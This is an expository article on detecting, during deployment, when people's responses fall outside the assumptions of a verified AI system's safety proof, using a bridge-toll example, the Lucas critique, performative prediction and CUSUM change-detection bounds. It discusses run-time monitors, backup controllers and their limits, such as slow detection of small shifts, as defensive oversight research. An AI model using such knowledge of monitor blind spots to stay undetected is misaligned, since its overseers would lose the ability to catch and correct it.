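# Detecting in deployment that human responses have invalidated a verified social model

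## Verified social models and why they are monitored after deployment

A verified social model is a mathematical model of how people respond to an automated system, which the system's builders use to prove that the system is safe. The proof shows that the system meets its safety specification if people respond in the ways the model allows. Some AI safety researchers favour such proofs because testing alone can't cover everything a capable system might do. But people learn what the system does and work around it, or get used to it, and after a while the model may no longer describe how they respond. So the same researchers want someone to keep checking, while the system runs, whether people still respond as the proof assumes.

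Suppose a city uses an AI system to adjust its bridge tolls through the day so that the roads around a hospital stay clear for ambulances. The system's builders prove that it will keep them clear, provided that a 10% rise in the toll cuts bridge trips by 2 to 4%. If drivers react too little, the queue for the bridge backs up past the hospital. If they react too strongly, too many switch to the other crossing and clog its approach road, which serves the same hospital. The range from 2 to 4% is the response envelope, the set of human responses the proof allows for. The builders derived it by observing drivers before launch, and the population's behaviour at that time is the certified baseline.

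### What a proof relative to a model covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, including what its builders are unsure of. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and outsiders can audit this certificate. In the toll city, the world model contains the road network and the drivers, and the specification might be that no ambulance waits more than two minutes on the approach roads.

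The strongest guarantee a verifier can provide is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation is weaker, and an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computing time is weaker still.

All of these need the world model, because without one a verifier can only check relations between the system's inputs and outputs. It could confirm that the toll never exceeds a legal cap, but not that ambulances get through, because that depends on what drivers do. Any argument that ambulances get through must therefore include a claim about drivers. A proof checker takes that claim as given, so it can confirm every step of the argument and the hospital road can still jam if the claim is false.

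Dalrymple and colleagues address the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That seems right, and monitoring depends on it, because the city can then measure whether a 10% rise still cuts trips by 2 to 4%. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is less convincing for social systems. Such models may be possible, but a model good enough for a machine to plan with need not be one that humans can audit, and it need not stay accurate once the machine starts acting on the people in it.

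They doubt that people can be modelled precisely, noting that a model of human behaviour that was both interpretable and highly accurate would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They instead use nondeterminism, in the sense computer scientists use for automata. The model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every one of them. The toll envelope is a small example, because the proof has to hold for any cut in drivers' trips between 2% and 4% and doesn't depend on a forecast of 3%.

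A wider set makes the proof more robust, but fewer policies can pass. If the builders allowed for anything from 0 to 10%, there might be no toll policy that passes, or only one too cautious to be much use to the city. The builders therefore have a standing reason to keep the set narrow, which means drivers' behavior can more easily fall outside it.

Doubt about the model can also go into the guarantee as a number. Suppose the builders have a proof covering n steps, and believe the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then, in the simple illustration that Dalrymple and colleagues give, they should believe the specification will hold in the real world with probability at least (1−ε)^n. Let a step be a day and let ε be one in a thousand. Over 30 days the guarantee is 0.999^30, or about 97%. Over a year it is 0.999^365, which is about 69%. (These are lower bounds, because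 a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.)

The multiplication works if ε is the chance that the model fails on any one day, given that it has held up so far. Engineers might be able to estimate that chance for a machine part, but it's hard to see how anyone would arrive at one in a thousand for drivers, or why the figure would stay the same from month to month. Drivers learn more about the tolls the longer they live with them, and what they learn depends on what the toll system has been doing.

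### Why people's responses don't hold still

Economists have also run into this problem. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticised the practice of estimating equations for the economy from past data and then using them to simulate new policies. He argued that the equations summarise the best decisions people could make given what they expected. The best decision depends on the policy in force, so changing the policy changes the equations. This argument is known as the Lucas critique. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his model, firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected. While average inflation stays constant, the data show what looks like a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If a government permanently raises inflation to exploit this trade-off, firms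 come to expect the higher rate and the extra output disappears.

The errors can be large. Lucas calculated that, in the extreme case, an investment tax credit has about seven times the effect when firms expect it to be temporary as when they expect it to last. With more realistic assumptions, the ratio was still about 4.5. Drivers' responses to a 10% toll rise also depend on how long they expect it to last. They may put off a trip if they think it is for this Friday only, or change jobs if they think it is permanent. Lucas also insisted that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can evaluate a new policy. The toll system's excellent predictions of tomorrow's traffic therefore don't show that the envelope would hold under a pattern of tolls its builders have never tried. He did think that responses become more predictable when people know and understand the rule behind a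 policy. By that reasoning, the city should publish how it sets the tolls.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a machine learning version of this problem. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Standard theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. The paper replaces this with a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys the model with parameters θ. The performative risk, PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ), is the model's expected loss ℓ on the data that its own deployment brings about. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it induces, so that retraining on those data would return the same model.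 It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model may not be optimal. In the paper's toy example, a coin's bias depends on a feature and also on the score the model gives the coin. If the feature's own weight is 0.2 and the feedback has strength 0.2, a model fitted before deployment uses a weight of 0.2, repeated retraining settles at the stable weight of 0.25, and the optimal weight is 0.33.

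Stable models are hard to monitor. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never refute the model's optimality, even when a better model exists. Accuracy is also a poor measure of safety. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a toll system could accurately forecast a jam outside a hospital that its own forecast helped cause. The city does better to monitor the specific assumption that the model's proof uses than forecast error in general.

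To some extent, builders already put the distribution map into the world model and prove the system safe with people's reactions included, since the envelope is a statement about those reactions. But the basic theory leaves out memory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in this theory, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Drivers, however, remember earlier tolls. After a year of changing tolls, some have found the back streets and others have moved house, so the same 10% rise now affects a different public. Other changes, such as an ageing population, would have happened without the system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls these exogenous drift, and calls the changes that the system causes performative drift.

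### Proposals for the running system

Dalrymple and colleagues tell designers to assume that the data will shift, because using powerful AI itself creates new situations. In their example, an autonomous car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. That inference may stop holding if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. An invalidation is a change of this kind, in which new human responses make a claim that the safety case relies on false.

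They therefore propose that people should be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts of the world model during deployment. If there are signs that the model is inaccurate, the operator could disable the AI system. Nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so there should also be a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. Control engineers call one form of this arrangement the Simplex pattern. In their autonomous car example, the backup has to satisfy a smaller core specification and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The toll city's backup might be the fixed price list it used before.

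They also suggest authorising the system for a fixed period, after which it must shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period also makes the proof easier because it covers less time. With the figures above, the guarantee is 97% for a 30-day licence and 69% for a one-year licence. But renewal helps only if somebody observes the drivers again each time. If the city renews twelve times using the original traffic survey, the twelve guarantees multiply to about 70%, roughly the same as for the one-year licence.

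The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme built on these ideas. Version 1.1 of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. A backup policy would take over whenever verification of the high-performance policy failed. The backup would perform less well but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple also wanted run-time checks of incoming data against the model, especially against "the propositions claimed about it in a safety proof". For the tolls, that means monitoring the 2 to 4%. Early applications were to be in areas that, in principle, scientists already understand and can predict, with power grids and supply chains among the candidates. Traffic flow would probably qualify,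 but it is harder to argue that drivers' minds would.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, so a dedicated machine-learning team no longer seemed worth funding. His successor as programme director, Nora Ammann, issued version 2.0 of the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports moving £18 million from fine-tuning models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and has redirected the programme towards making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first.

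The plan still includes run-time monitoring. Ammann describes it as defence in depth, an extra layer that checks whether observations fit the mathematical model of the environment. For some automated physical systems, she envisages a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together. This is a demanding standard because the certificate has to account for the time the monitor takes to detect a problem and for whatever happens in the meantime.

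In the toll city, that time could be long. Suppose drivers grow used to the tolls, and a 10% rise now cuts trips by only 1%. The city doesn't observe this response directly. It has daily traffic counts, which also vary with the weather and school holidays, so it may need many days of data to tell a real change from a run of unusual days. Meanwhile, the system keeps setting tolls based on how drivers used to respond, and ambulances get stuck in traffic. Can the city notice the change and act on it before the harm is large?

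## What it means for human responses to invalidate a model

Before the city can look for an invalidation, it has to decide which changes in drivers' responses count as one. The function r(x, a) gives the population's response when the system takes action a in situation x. In the toll city, the action might be a 10% rise, the situation a wet Friday evening, and the response the average cut in bridge trips. The response envelope, E(x, a), may also depend on the situation and action. The proof requires r(x, a) to lie in E(x, a) for every situation and action that can occur. An invalidation happens as soon as r(x, a) falls outside E(x, a) for even one such pair.

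Large changes can therefore be harmless. If a 10% rise used to cut trips by 2.1% and now cuts them by 3.9%, drivers have become nearly twice as responsive, but the proof still holds. A much smaller change can invalidate it. Suppose drivers start ignoring the tolls on the five evenings a year when the football stadium fills up, and a 10% rise cuts trips by only 0.5% on those evenings. If the cut on every other day is 3%, the yearly average falls from 3% to 2.97%. Nobody watching the average would notice, yet the proof's assumption is false on those five evenings, when the hospital road is probably at its fullest.

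Human responses can invalidate a model without causing an accident. A response of 2 to 4% is enough to keep the hospital road clear, but on a quiet night ambulances would get through whatever drivers did. If responses leave that range, the city loses its reason for believing that ambulances will always get through. The definition also requires that drivers' responses have changed. If the builders botched the original survey and drivers never responded by 2 to 4%, the model was wrong from the start. The city should withdraw the system in that case too, but there is no date on which drivers changed.

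### Noise, a new mix of drivers and bad forecasts

Suppose that weather, roadworks and school holidays make the cut the city measures each day vary around the true average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Even if the true average is 3%, in the middle of the envelope, the measured cut will fall outside 2 to 4% on about five days in six. None of those days invalidates the model, because the envelope limits the average response. Dalrymple and colleagues allow each behaviour in the model's set to be random, so the builders can include this daily variation from the start.

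The right response to a change in the mix of people is less clear. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of data shift. In a covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the same input still leads to the same outcomes. In a concept shift, the way outcomes depend on inputs changes. The paper's example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from their age. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, only the inputs have shifted, and the model still predicts well because its training data include plenty of young adults. If a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, the risk at a given age changes. An input shift can also do harm, for example if patients are much older than anyone in the training data. The WATCH method adapts to mild input shifts and raises an alarm for harmful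 shifts.

This distinction doesn't by itself determine whether the model is invalidated. Suppose half the drivers are commuters, who cut their trips by 1% when the toll rises by 10%, and the other half are on leisure trips and cut them by 5%. The total cut is 3%. If the leisure share falls to 40%, the total cut becomes 2.6% and the proof still holds. If it falls to 20%, the total cut is 1.8%, which is outside the envelope, although no individual driver's response has changed. This invalidates the model because the proof relies on the combined response of all drivers. The builders could write separate envelopes for commuters and leisure drivers, but the proof would then need an assumption about the mix, and that assumption would fail instead.

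Most operators would probably watch for a fall in predictive accuracy, which is a poor guide in both directions. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, argued that economic forecasts mainly fail because an average level has shifted, and not because people's reactions have changed. Some algebra shows why. Suppose the city forecasts trips as their usual number minus b times the gap between today's toll and the usual toll. If drivers' true response changes from b to b*, the forecast is wrong by (b − b*) times the gap. The gap is positive on some days and negative on others, so the errors average out to zero. Now suppose a new shopping centre adds 5,000 trips a day. The forecast is 5,000 too low every single day, while drivers respond to tolls just as they did before. (The proof may also depend on the volume of traffic, but that is a separate assumption.)

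Hendry also simulated how hard a changed reaction is to detect. He took two variables that each depend on the previous values of both, ran them for 120 periods, and halfway through reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients while keeping the averages fixed. Over 1,000 runs, standard tests with a 5% false alarm rate found the break less than 25% of the time, even with critical values that assume its date is known. Yet most of the effects of a policy intervention had changed sign, so a government relying on a model fitted to the whole period would have been badly misled. Because changes that leave the averages alone are so hard to detect, Hendry and Santos (2008) concentrated on shifts in level in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*.

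### Hard cases

In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of the autonomous car, any increase in human drivers' aggression can make a failure rate inferred from test miles inaccurate. A proof that covers a set of behaviours can tolerate some increase. Suppose the proof assumes that every driver leaves a gap of at least one second when cutting in. If drivers who used to leave two seconds now leave one and a half, they are more aggressive, but the proof still holds. If some drivers start leaving 0.8 seconds, the model is invalid, even if nobody has crashed and the average gap has hardly changed.

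Self-fulfilling predictions are a worse case. Fybish and Susnjak discuss hospital models that predict which patients will die. After a poor prognosis, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Suppose the hospital's safety proof assumes that doctors withdraw treatment from at most 15% of the patients the model flags. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, give a formula for a pessimistic prognosis that makes the bad outcome more likely. The original probability p becomes (1 − a)p + a, where a is the strength of the effect. If withdrawal always leads to death, a is the share of flagged patients whose treatment the doctors withdraw. With p at 60% and a at 10%, 64% of flagged patients die. If doctors come to trust the model more and a rises to 40%, which is far above the assumed limit, 76% die. The model's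 predictions of death are then right more often, so a monitor that tracks their accuracy would record an improvement even though the proof's assumption no longer holds.

Accuracy can also fall while the proof remains sound. Kirev and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that predicts a road will be clear, so drivers crowd onto it. If the builders' model already includes that crowding, the app's wrong prediction is not evidence against the proof.

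If the toll never varied, the toll city's traffic counts would show how many drivers cross at that toll, but not how many would stay away if it rose by 10%. The true response could drop from 3% to 1% without changing the counts. If the system can still raise the toll, the drop would invalidate the model, because the proof relies on what would happen if it did. The city might find out only after a big accident, when the system raises the toll to clear the road and the queue doesn't shrink. If the system can never change the toll, the proof doesn't need an assumption about how drivers respond to an increase.

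Even if a toll varies, the city learns only how drivers respond under the current rule for setting it, as the Lucas critique implies. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) gives two reasons why an economic model can look stable: policy may barely have changed, or people's responses may depend only weakly on policy. Roughly, the change in a response is the change in the policy rule multiplied by how sensitive the response is to the rule, so it is small if either factor is small. Only low sensitivity is reassuring to a city that plans to change its rule. To find out whether sensitivity is low, the city would have to vary the tolls on purpose.

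### Why the cause matters

Nothing in the definition depends on what caused the change, but the remedy does. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both possible causes into one formula. After an operator deploys a model with parameters θ, the data at time t have the distribution

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t.

Here D(θ) is the part of the data that reacts to the model, which is the source of performative drift. P_t is the part that changes for outside reasons, which is the source of exogenous drift. The weight α_t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the data that comes from P_t.

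Lee and Zrnic use this to work out when retraining, or refitting the model to the latest data each round, succeeds. They compare the deployed model with the performatively stable one, which is the best model for the data it produces. Each round multiplies the distance between the two by at most (1 − α_t)εβ/μ, where ε is how much the data change when the model changes, β is how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and μ is how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. Suppose εβ/μ is 1.25. If all the data respond to the model, the factor is above one and retraining is not guaranteed to converge. If 40% of the data come from outside (α_t = 0.4), the factor is 0.75 and the distance shrinks by at least a quarter each round. An outside component can therefore make retraining more stable. But when P_t moves, the stable model moves too, and the bound on the operator's accumulated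 extra loss grows with the distance it travels. Retraining works under mild outside drift but does badly when the outside world changes quickly and unpredictably.

In the toll city, drivers might respond less because a year of changing tolls has led them to learn the back streets. This is performative drift. Retraining the system changes the tolls, which may change the drivers' responses again, so an envelope measured under the old tolls could be out of date soon after the new ones start. Withdrawing the system might bring back some of the old responses, but drivers would still know the back streets.

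Alternatively, drivers might respond less because a railway line has closed and they have no other way to get to work. This is exogenous drift, and withdrawing the toll system wouldn't reverse it, so the city needs a new survey and a new proof. Retraining alone doesn't restore the proof in either case, because it improves the system's fit to the data without checking the result against the safety specification. Traffic data collected under a single toll policy can't distinguish the two causes, because they show only the combined effect.

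A deployed model and outside events can each cause either of the shifts that Prinster and colleagues distinguish. In Fybish and Susnjak's examples, the model is the cause. A system that sorts patients by urgency may change which patients turn up, which shifts the inputs. A high predicted risk of readmission may lead a hospital to arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission, which changes the relation of outcomes to inputs. An ageing population and a new microbe can have the same two effects with no model involved.

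### Economists' tests of the Lucas critique

If people's responses change whenever policy does, as Lucas argued, economists should be able to find the breaks in past data. They have mainly looked for them with tests of superexogeneity, one of which Robert Engle and David Hendry proposed. Roughly, an economic relationship is superexogenous if its coefficients stay the same when the process that generates its explanatory variables changes. Drivers' response to tolls would pass if it stayed the same after the city changed its rule for setting them. The economist first models the explanatory variables and looks for breaks in them, such as a change in how a central bank sets interest rates, then checks whether the same breaks appear in the relationship of interest.

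Hurn and Muscatelli (1992), in *Testing Superexogeneity*, applied this method to the British public's demand for money (cash and bank deposits). They found large breaks in the processes behind interest rates, inflation and wealth, but money demand seemed to depend on these variables in the same way as before. This was a typical result. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected the articles in a major citation index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper, and found almost no evidence for his critique. A meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), concluded that support for the critique disappears once one discounts models with questionable specifications.

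Economists had found few breaks in equations fitted to past data, either because people's responses had hardly changed or because the tests were too weak to detect the change. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied the superexogeneity test to a simulated economy in which he had verified that the critique matters quantitatively. In small samples, the test couldn't detect it. Rudebusch objected that this kind of simulated economy captures real economic dynamics poorly. In his own simulations, with forward-looking people and policy shifts as large as those in American history, equations fitted to past data changed very little. On his account, economists had found few breaks because the breaks were small.

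Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, measured how weak the tests are. They simulated an economy whose central bank starts to respond much more strongly to inflation, as the US Federal Reserve did around 1980. Each of their 20,000 runs had 82 quarters of data before the change and 61 after it. They set the tests to give a false alarm 5% of the time when policy stayed the same. When policy did change, the standard superexogeneity test detected the resulting break in the inflation equation 9% of the time. It detected the break in the output equation 2% of the time, less often than random alarms at the 5% rate would have.

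The standard test did so badly partly because it assumes that the unexplained shocks to output and inflation stay the same size, and the new policy made them less than half as large. After Lubik and Surico corrected for this, the detection rate rose to 11% for output and 46% for inflation. Increasing the data to 150 quarters on each side of the policy change raised the rate for inflation to 76% but left the rate for output at 11%.

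In actual US data from 1960 to 2005, the uncorrected test found no break in the output or inflation equations. The corrected test found breaks in both, dated to 1983 and 1981, shortly after the change in Federal Reserve policy. Rudebusch may still be right that many such breaks are small, but in this case economists who relied on the usual, uncorrected test would have missed the change.

The toll city should therefore be wary of a monitor that never raises an alarm. Before launch, it could simulate drivers whose response falls from 3% to 1% and count how often the monitor detects the change. If it does so in only 11% of simulations, a year without alarms is hardly any evidence that the proof still applies.

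## The shortest possible delay in detecting a change

Suppose that one day drivers' response to a 10% toll rise drops from 3% to 1%. The city doesn't know the date, and its daily measurements are too noisy for any single day's data to reveal the drop. Statisticians call the problem of how soon the best possible monitor could raise an alarm quickest change detection, and in simple cases they know the answer exactly. For this drop, the shortest possible delay is about six weeks on average, if the city accepts a false alarm every 1,000 days or so.

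### Adding up the evidence

The theory assumes that each measurement comes from a probability distribution f₀ before the change and from another, f₁, afterwards. The moment of the switch is called the change point. In the toll city, both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, with f₀ centred at a cut of 3% and f₁ at a cut of 1%. In the simplest version of the theory, each day's measurement is independent of the others, and the monitor's designer knows both distributions but not the change point.

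Statisticians measure the evidence in an observation x by the log-likelihood ratio, ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where log is the natural logarithm. It is positive if x is more probable under the new distribution and negative if x is more probable under the old one. For the two toll curves it simplifies to ℓ(x) = 0.08 × (2 − x), with x in per cent. A day with a 2% cut in trips is evidence for neither distribution. A day with no cut adds 0.16 to the evidence for the new distribution, and a day with a 7% cut subtracts 0.4 from it.

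After the change, the average of ℓ(x) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which measures how much evidence each observation gives, on average, that the data come from the new distribution rather than the old. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are δ standard deviations apart, D = δ²/2. The drop from 3% to 1% is 0.4 standard deviations, so D is 0.08 a day. Random variation moves ℓ(x) up or down by about 0.4 a day, five times D, so the monitor needs many days. If the shift were half as large, each day would give a quarter as much evidence on average.

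Walter Shewhart's control chart, devised for factories, tests each measurement on its own. To have only one false alarm in 1,000 days, the city could raise an alarm only on a day when trips rose by more than 12% despite the higher toll. After the drop to 1%, such a day occurs about once in 280 days.

In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a detector that uses past measurements as well. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The sum W starts at zero, and on day n it becomes

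W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)).

CUSUM raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Suppose the city measures cuts of 6%, −4%, 1% and 5% on four successive days. The first day's evidence is −0.32, so W stays at zero. The second day adds 0.48 and the third adds 0.08, which brings W to 0.56. The fourth day lowers it to 0.32. The restart at zero matters because drivers may change years after launch. Without it, 1,000 normal days would leave the sum near −80, and after the change the sum would take about 1,000 days to climb back to zero.

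A lower threshold shortens the delay but lets ordinary noise trigger more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised an alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it gave a false alarm at observation 112. Designers therefore usually start by choosing γ, the average run length to false alarm, which is the expected time until an alarm when nothing has changed, and then look for the detector with the shortest delay.

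### Two definitions of the worst delay

The delay depends on what happened just before the change. If W is at 3 when drivers change, the alarm will probably come sooner than if W is at zero. No detector is best for every possible change point, so theorists compare detectors by their worst-case delay.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, founded this approach. Let T be the day of the alarm and ν the last day before the change. His criterion is the average delay under the least favourable change point and the least favourable history of measurements up to it:

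sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_ν].

The designer tries to minimize this delay while keeping the average run length to false alarm at γ or more. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) studies a milder measure of delay, sup_ν E_ν[T − ν | T > ν], which still takes the worst case over change points but averages over all the histories in which no alarm has yet sounded.

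Lorden's criterion allows observed events to trigger the change, while Pollak's assumes that the timing of the change is unrelated to the measurements. Moustakides (2008) shows this in *Sequential change detection revisited* and uses it to defend Lorden's criterion, which can look too pessimistic because it's hard to see why drivers would change exactly when the monitor is least ready. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain the difference with an adversary who picks the change point. The resulting delay is Lorden's if the adversary can see the measurements, and Pollak's if the adversary knows only how the detector performs on average.

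Lorden's criterion seems to fit the toll city better, because drivers sit in the same traffic that the city measures, and a week of jams may be what sends them looking for back streets. For CUSUM, the two criteria give the same number, because its average delay is longest when W is at zero at the change point, as it is on the day of launch.

### Why a cleverer detector doesn't help

Lorden proved that, for large γ, the worst-case average delay of any detector is at least about log γ / D, and that CUSUM achieves this bound. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended the lower bound to Pollak's criterion.

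Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain how Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves the bound. His argument uses a test that adds up the evidence from the day it starts and raises an alarm if the total reaches log γ. If nothing has changed, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most 1/γ. Lorden showed that if a new copy of the test starts every day and monitoring stops at the first alarm from any copy, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ days. He also showed that CUSUM is equivalent to running all these copies at once. The copy that starts just after the change gains D a day on average, so it takes about log γ / D days to raise an alarm.

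No detector can do much better, because over a short period changed drivers look much like unchanged ones. Any detector that averages at least 1,000 days to a false alarm must have some date at which, if it hasn't yet raised an alarm, its chance of a false alarm in the next ten days is at most 1%. If drivers change from 3% to 1% on that date, even the best possible test with a 1% chance of a false alarm detects the drop from ten days of data only 14% of the time.

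The same argument works in general. If a run of measurements contains total evidence V, it is e^V times as probable with changed drivers as with unchanged ones. Runs that lead to an alarm within a few days must be rare when nothing has changed, with a probability of very roughly 1/γ. For such runs to be common after the change, e^V must be about γ, so V must be about log γ. Changed drivers supply evidence at an average rate of D a day, whichever detector is used, so collecting enough takes about (log γ)/D days. The same limit applies to a neural network that uses the same daily measurements. To beat it, the city would need better data, such as records of individual journeys, which might raise D.

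In 1986 Moustakides strengthened Lorden's result by proving that, for independent data from known distributions, CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) described the problem of finding the exact optimum under Pollak's criterion as still open, apart from some special cases.

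The choice between CUSUM and its main alternative, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, makes little difference in practice. Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, while CUSUM uses only the largest. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) computed the delays of both in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. With γ at 1,000 and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the worst-case average delay was 243 observations for CUSUM and 299 for Shiryaev-Roberts. If the change comes long after launch, and the operator restarts the detector after each false alarm, Shiryaev-Roberts is slightly faster, at 194 observations against 206. For a shift of one standard deviation, the two differ by less than one observation on either measure.

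### Delays for the toll city

For a given γ, the delay is easiest to calculate if the data arrive continuously, because W then hits the threshold exactly instead of jumping past it. Chronopoulou and Fellouris (2011), in *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes*, derive the formulas. When evidence arrives at a steady rate, they come to

γ = (e^b − b − 1)/D and delay = (e^−b + b − 1)/D.

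The city picks γ, solves the first equation for the threshold b, and puts b into the second to get the delay. With γ at 1,000 days and D at 0.08, b is 4.45 and the delay is 43 days. A steady climb of 0.08 a day would take 56 days to reach 4.45. CUSUM is quicker because its restarts discard some of the evidence against a change.

| Shift in standard deviations | Example: average cut after a 10% toll rise | D per day | CUSUM's delay in days | log γ / D in days |
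|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | from 3% to 8% | 0.5 | 10.5 | 14 |
| 0.5 | from 3% to 0.5% | 0.125 | 31 | 55 |
| 0.4 | from 3% to 1% | 0.08 | 43 | 86 |
| 0.1 | from 2.1% to 1.6% | 0.005 | 243 | 1,382 |

The city measures once a day instead of continuously, but this hardly changes the delay. Moustakides and colleagues computed delays of 10.25, 30.58 and 242.97 observations for shifts of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively.

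The smallest shift invalidates the model only if drivers were already near the edge of the response envelope, as they are in the table's example. The city could then take eight months to notice that drivers have left the envelope.

The simple formula log γ / D overstates the delay in every row of the table. In the last row it gives 1,382 days, which can't be the shortest possible delay, because an alarm clock that rings every 1,000 days, whatever the traffic does, has a γ of 1,000 and never takes longer than 1,000 days to ring after a change. The formula becomes accurate only as γ grows, and how large γ must be depends on D. When γ times D is large, the delay is close to (log γ + log D − 1)/D. The simple formula leaves out log D − 1, which is −1.7 for the largest shift in the table and −6.3 for the smallest, compared with a log γ of 6.9. For the smallest shift, γ would have to be about 10^30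 days before the simple formula came within 10% of the true delay.

Making false alarms rarer adds little delay when the shift is large and a lot when it is small. If γ rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the computed delay goes from 10 to 15 observations for a shift of one standard deviation, but from 243 to 605 for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

Delays in single runs vary widely around these averages. In the simulation by Xie and colleagues, the alarm came after 60 observations, although the formula gives an average of 227 for that shift and threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a shift of the same size with a related detector, which starts from a prior probability of change, and the detector took about 500 observations. Both runs are consistent with the bound, which limits the average delay under the worst conditions. If the city's monitor catches its first real change within a week,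 that may be luck. The next change might do harm for months before the monitor detects it.

### Correlated days and unknown responses

These delays assume that each day's measurement is independent of the last. Traffic isn't like that, because a wet Monday often comes before a wet Tuesday. Polunchenko and Raghavan study a simple kind of dependence,

X_n = μ + λX_{n−1} + ε_n,

in which a fraction λ of one day's deviation carries over to the next and ε_n is fresh noise. If the designer knows λ and it doesn't change, the solution is to subtract λX_{n−1} from each measurement. What remains is independent from day to day, so ordinary CUSUM works on it.

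The delay still grows, because correlated days repeat some information. If λ is 0.5 and the overall spread of the measurements is still 5 percentage points, three days give the city about as much information as one independent day would. For the drop from 3% to 1%, D falls from 0.08 to 0.027 and the average delay rises from 43 days to 93.

Ignoring the correlation is worse. If the city set up its CUSUM for independent days, wet weeks would look like a change in drivers, and the chart would give a false alarm every two or three months instead of every 1,000 days. Polunchenko and Raghavan note that many earlier studies found that charts designed for independent data lead to seriously misleading conclusions on correlated data.

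The theory is also weaker when observations are dependent. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) explains that the classic optimality proof for a closely related test then fails, leaving only results for the limit of very rare errors. Lai's lower bound on the delay covers dependent data, with D replaced by the long-run rate at which evidence builds up, but it too is a result for large γ. The table shows how inaccurate such results can be when the shift is small, so for small shifts in correlated social data, the city should probably trust its own simulations more than the formula.

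The calculation also assumes that the city knows both distributions, but the city has to estimate the first from a survey of drivers before launch. With 100 independent days of data, the estimated average would typically be off by about half a percentage point. If drivers' true response were 2.5% rather than 3%, the CUSUM in the example would give a false alarm about every 300 days. The city could compensate by raising the threshold, but it would then take longer to detect real changes.

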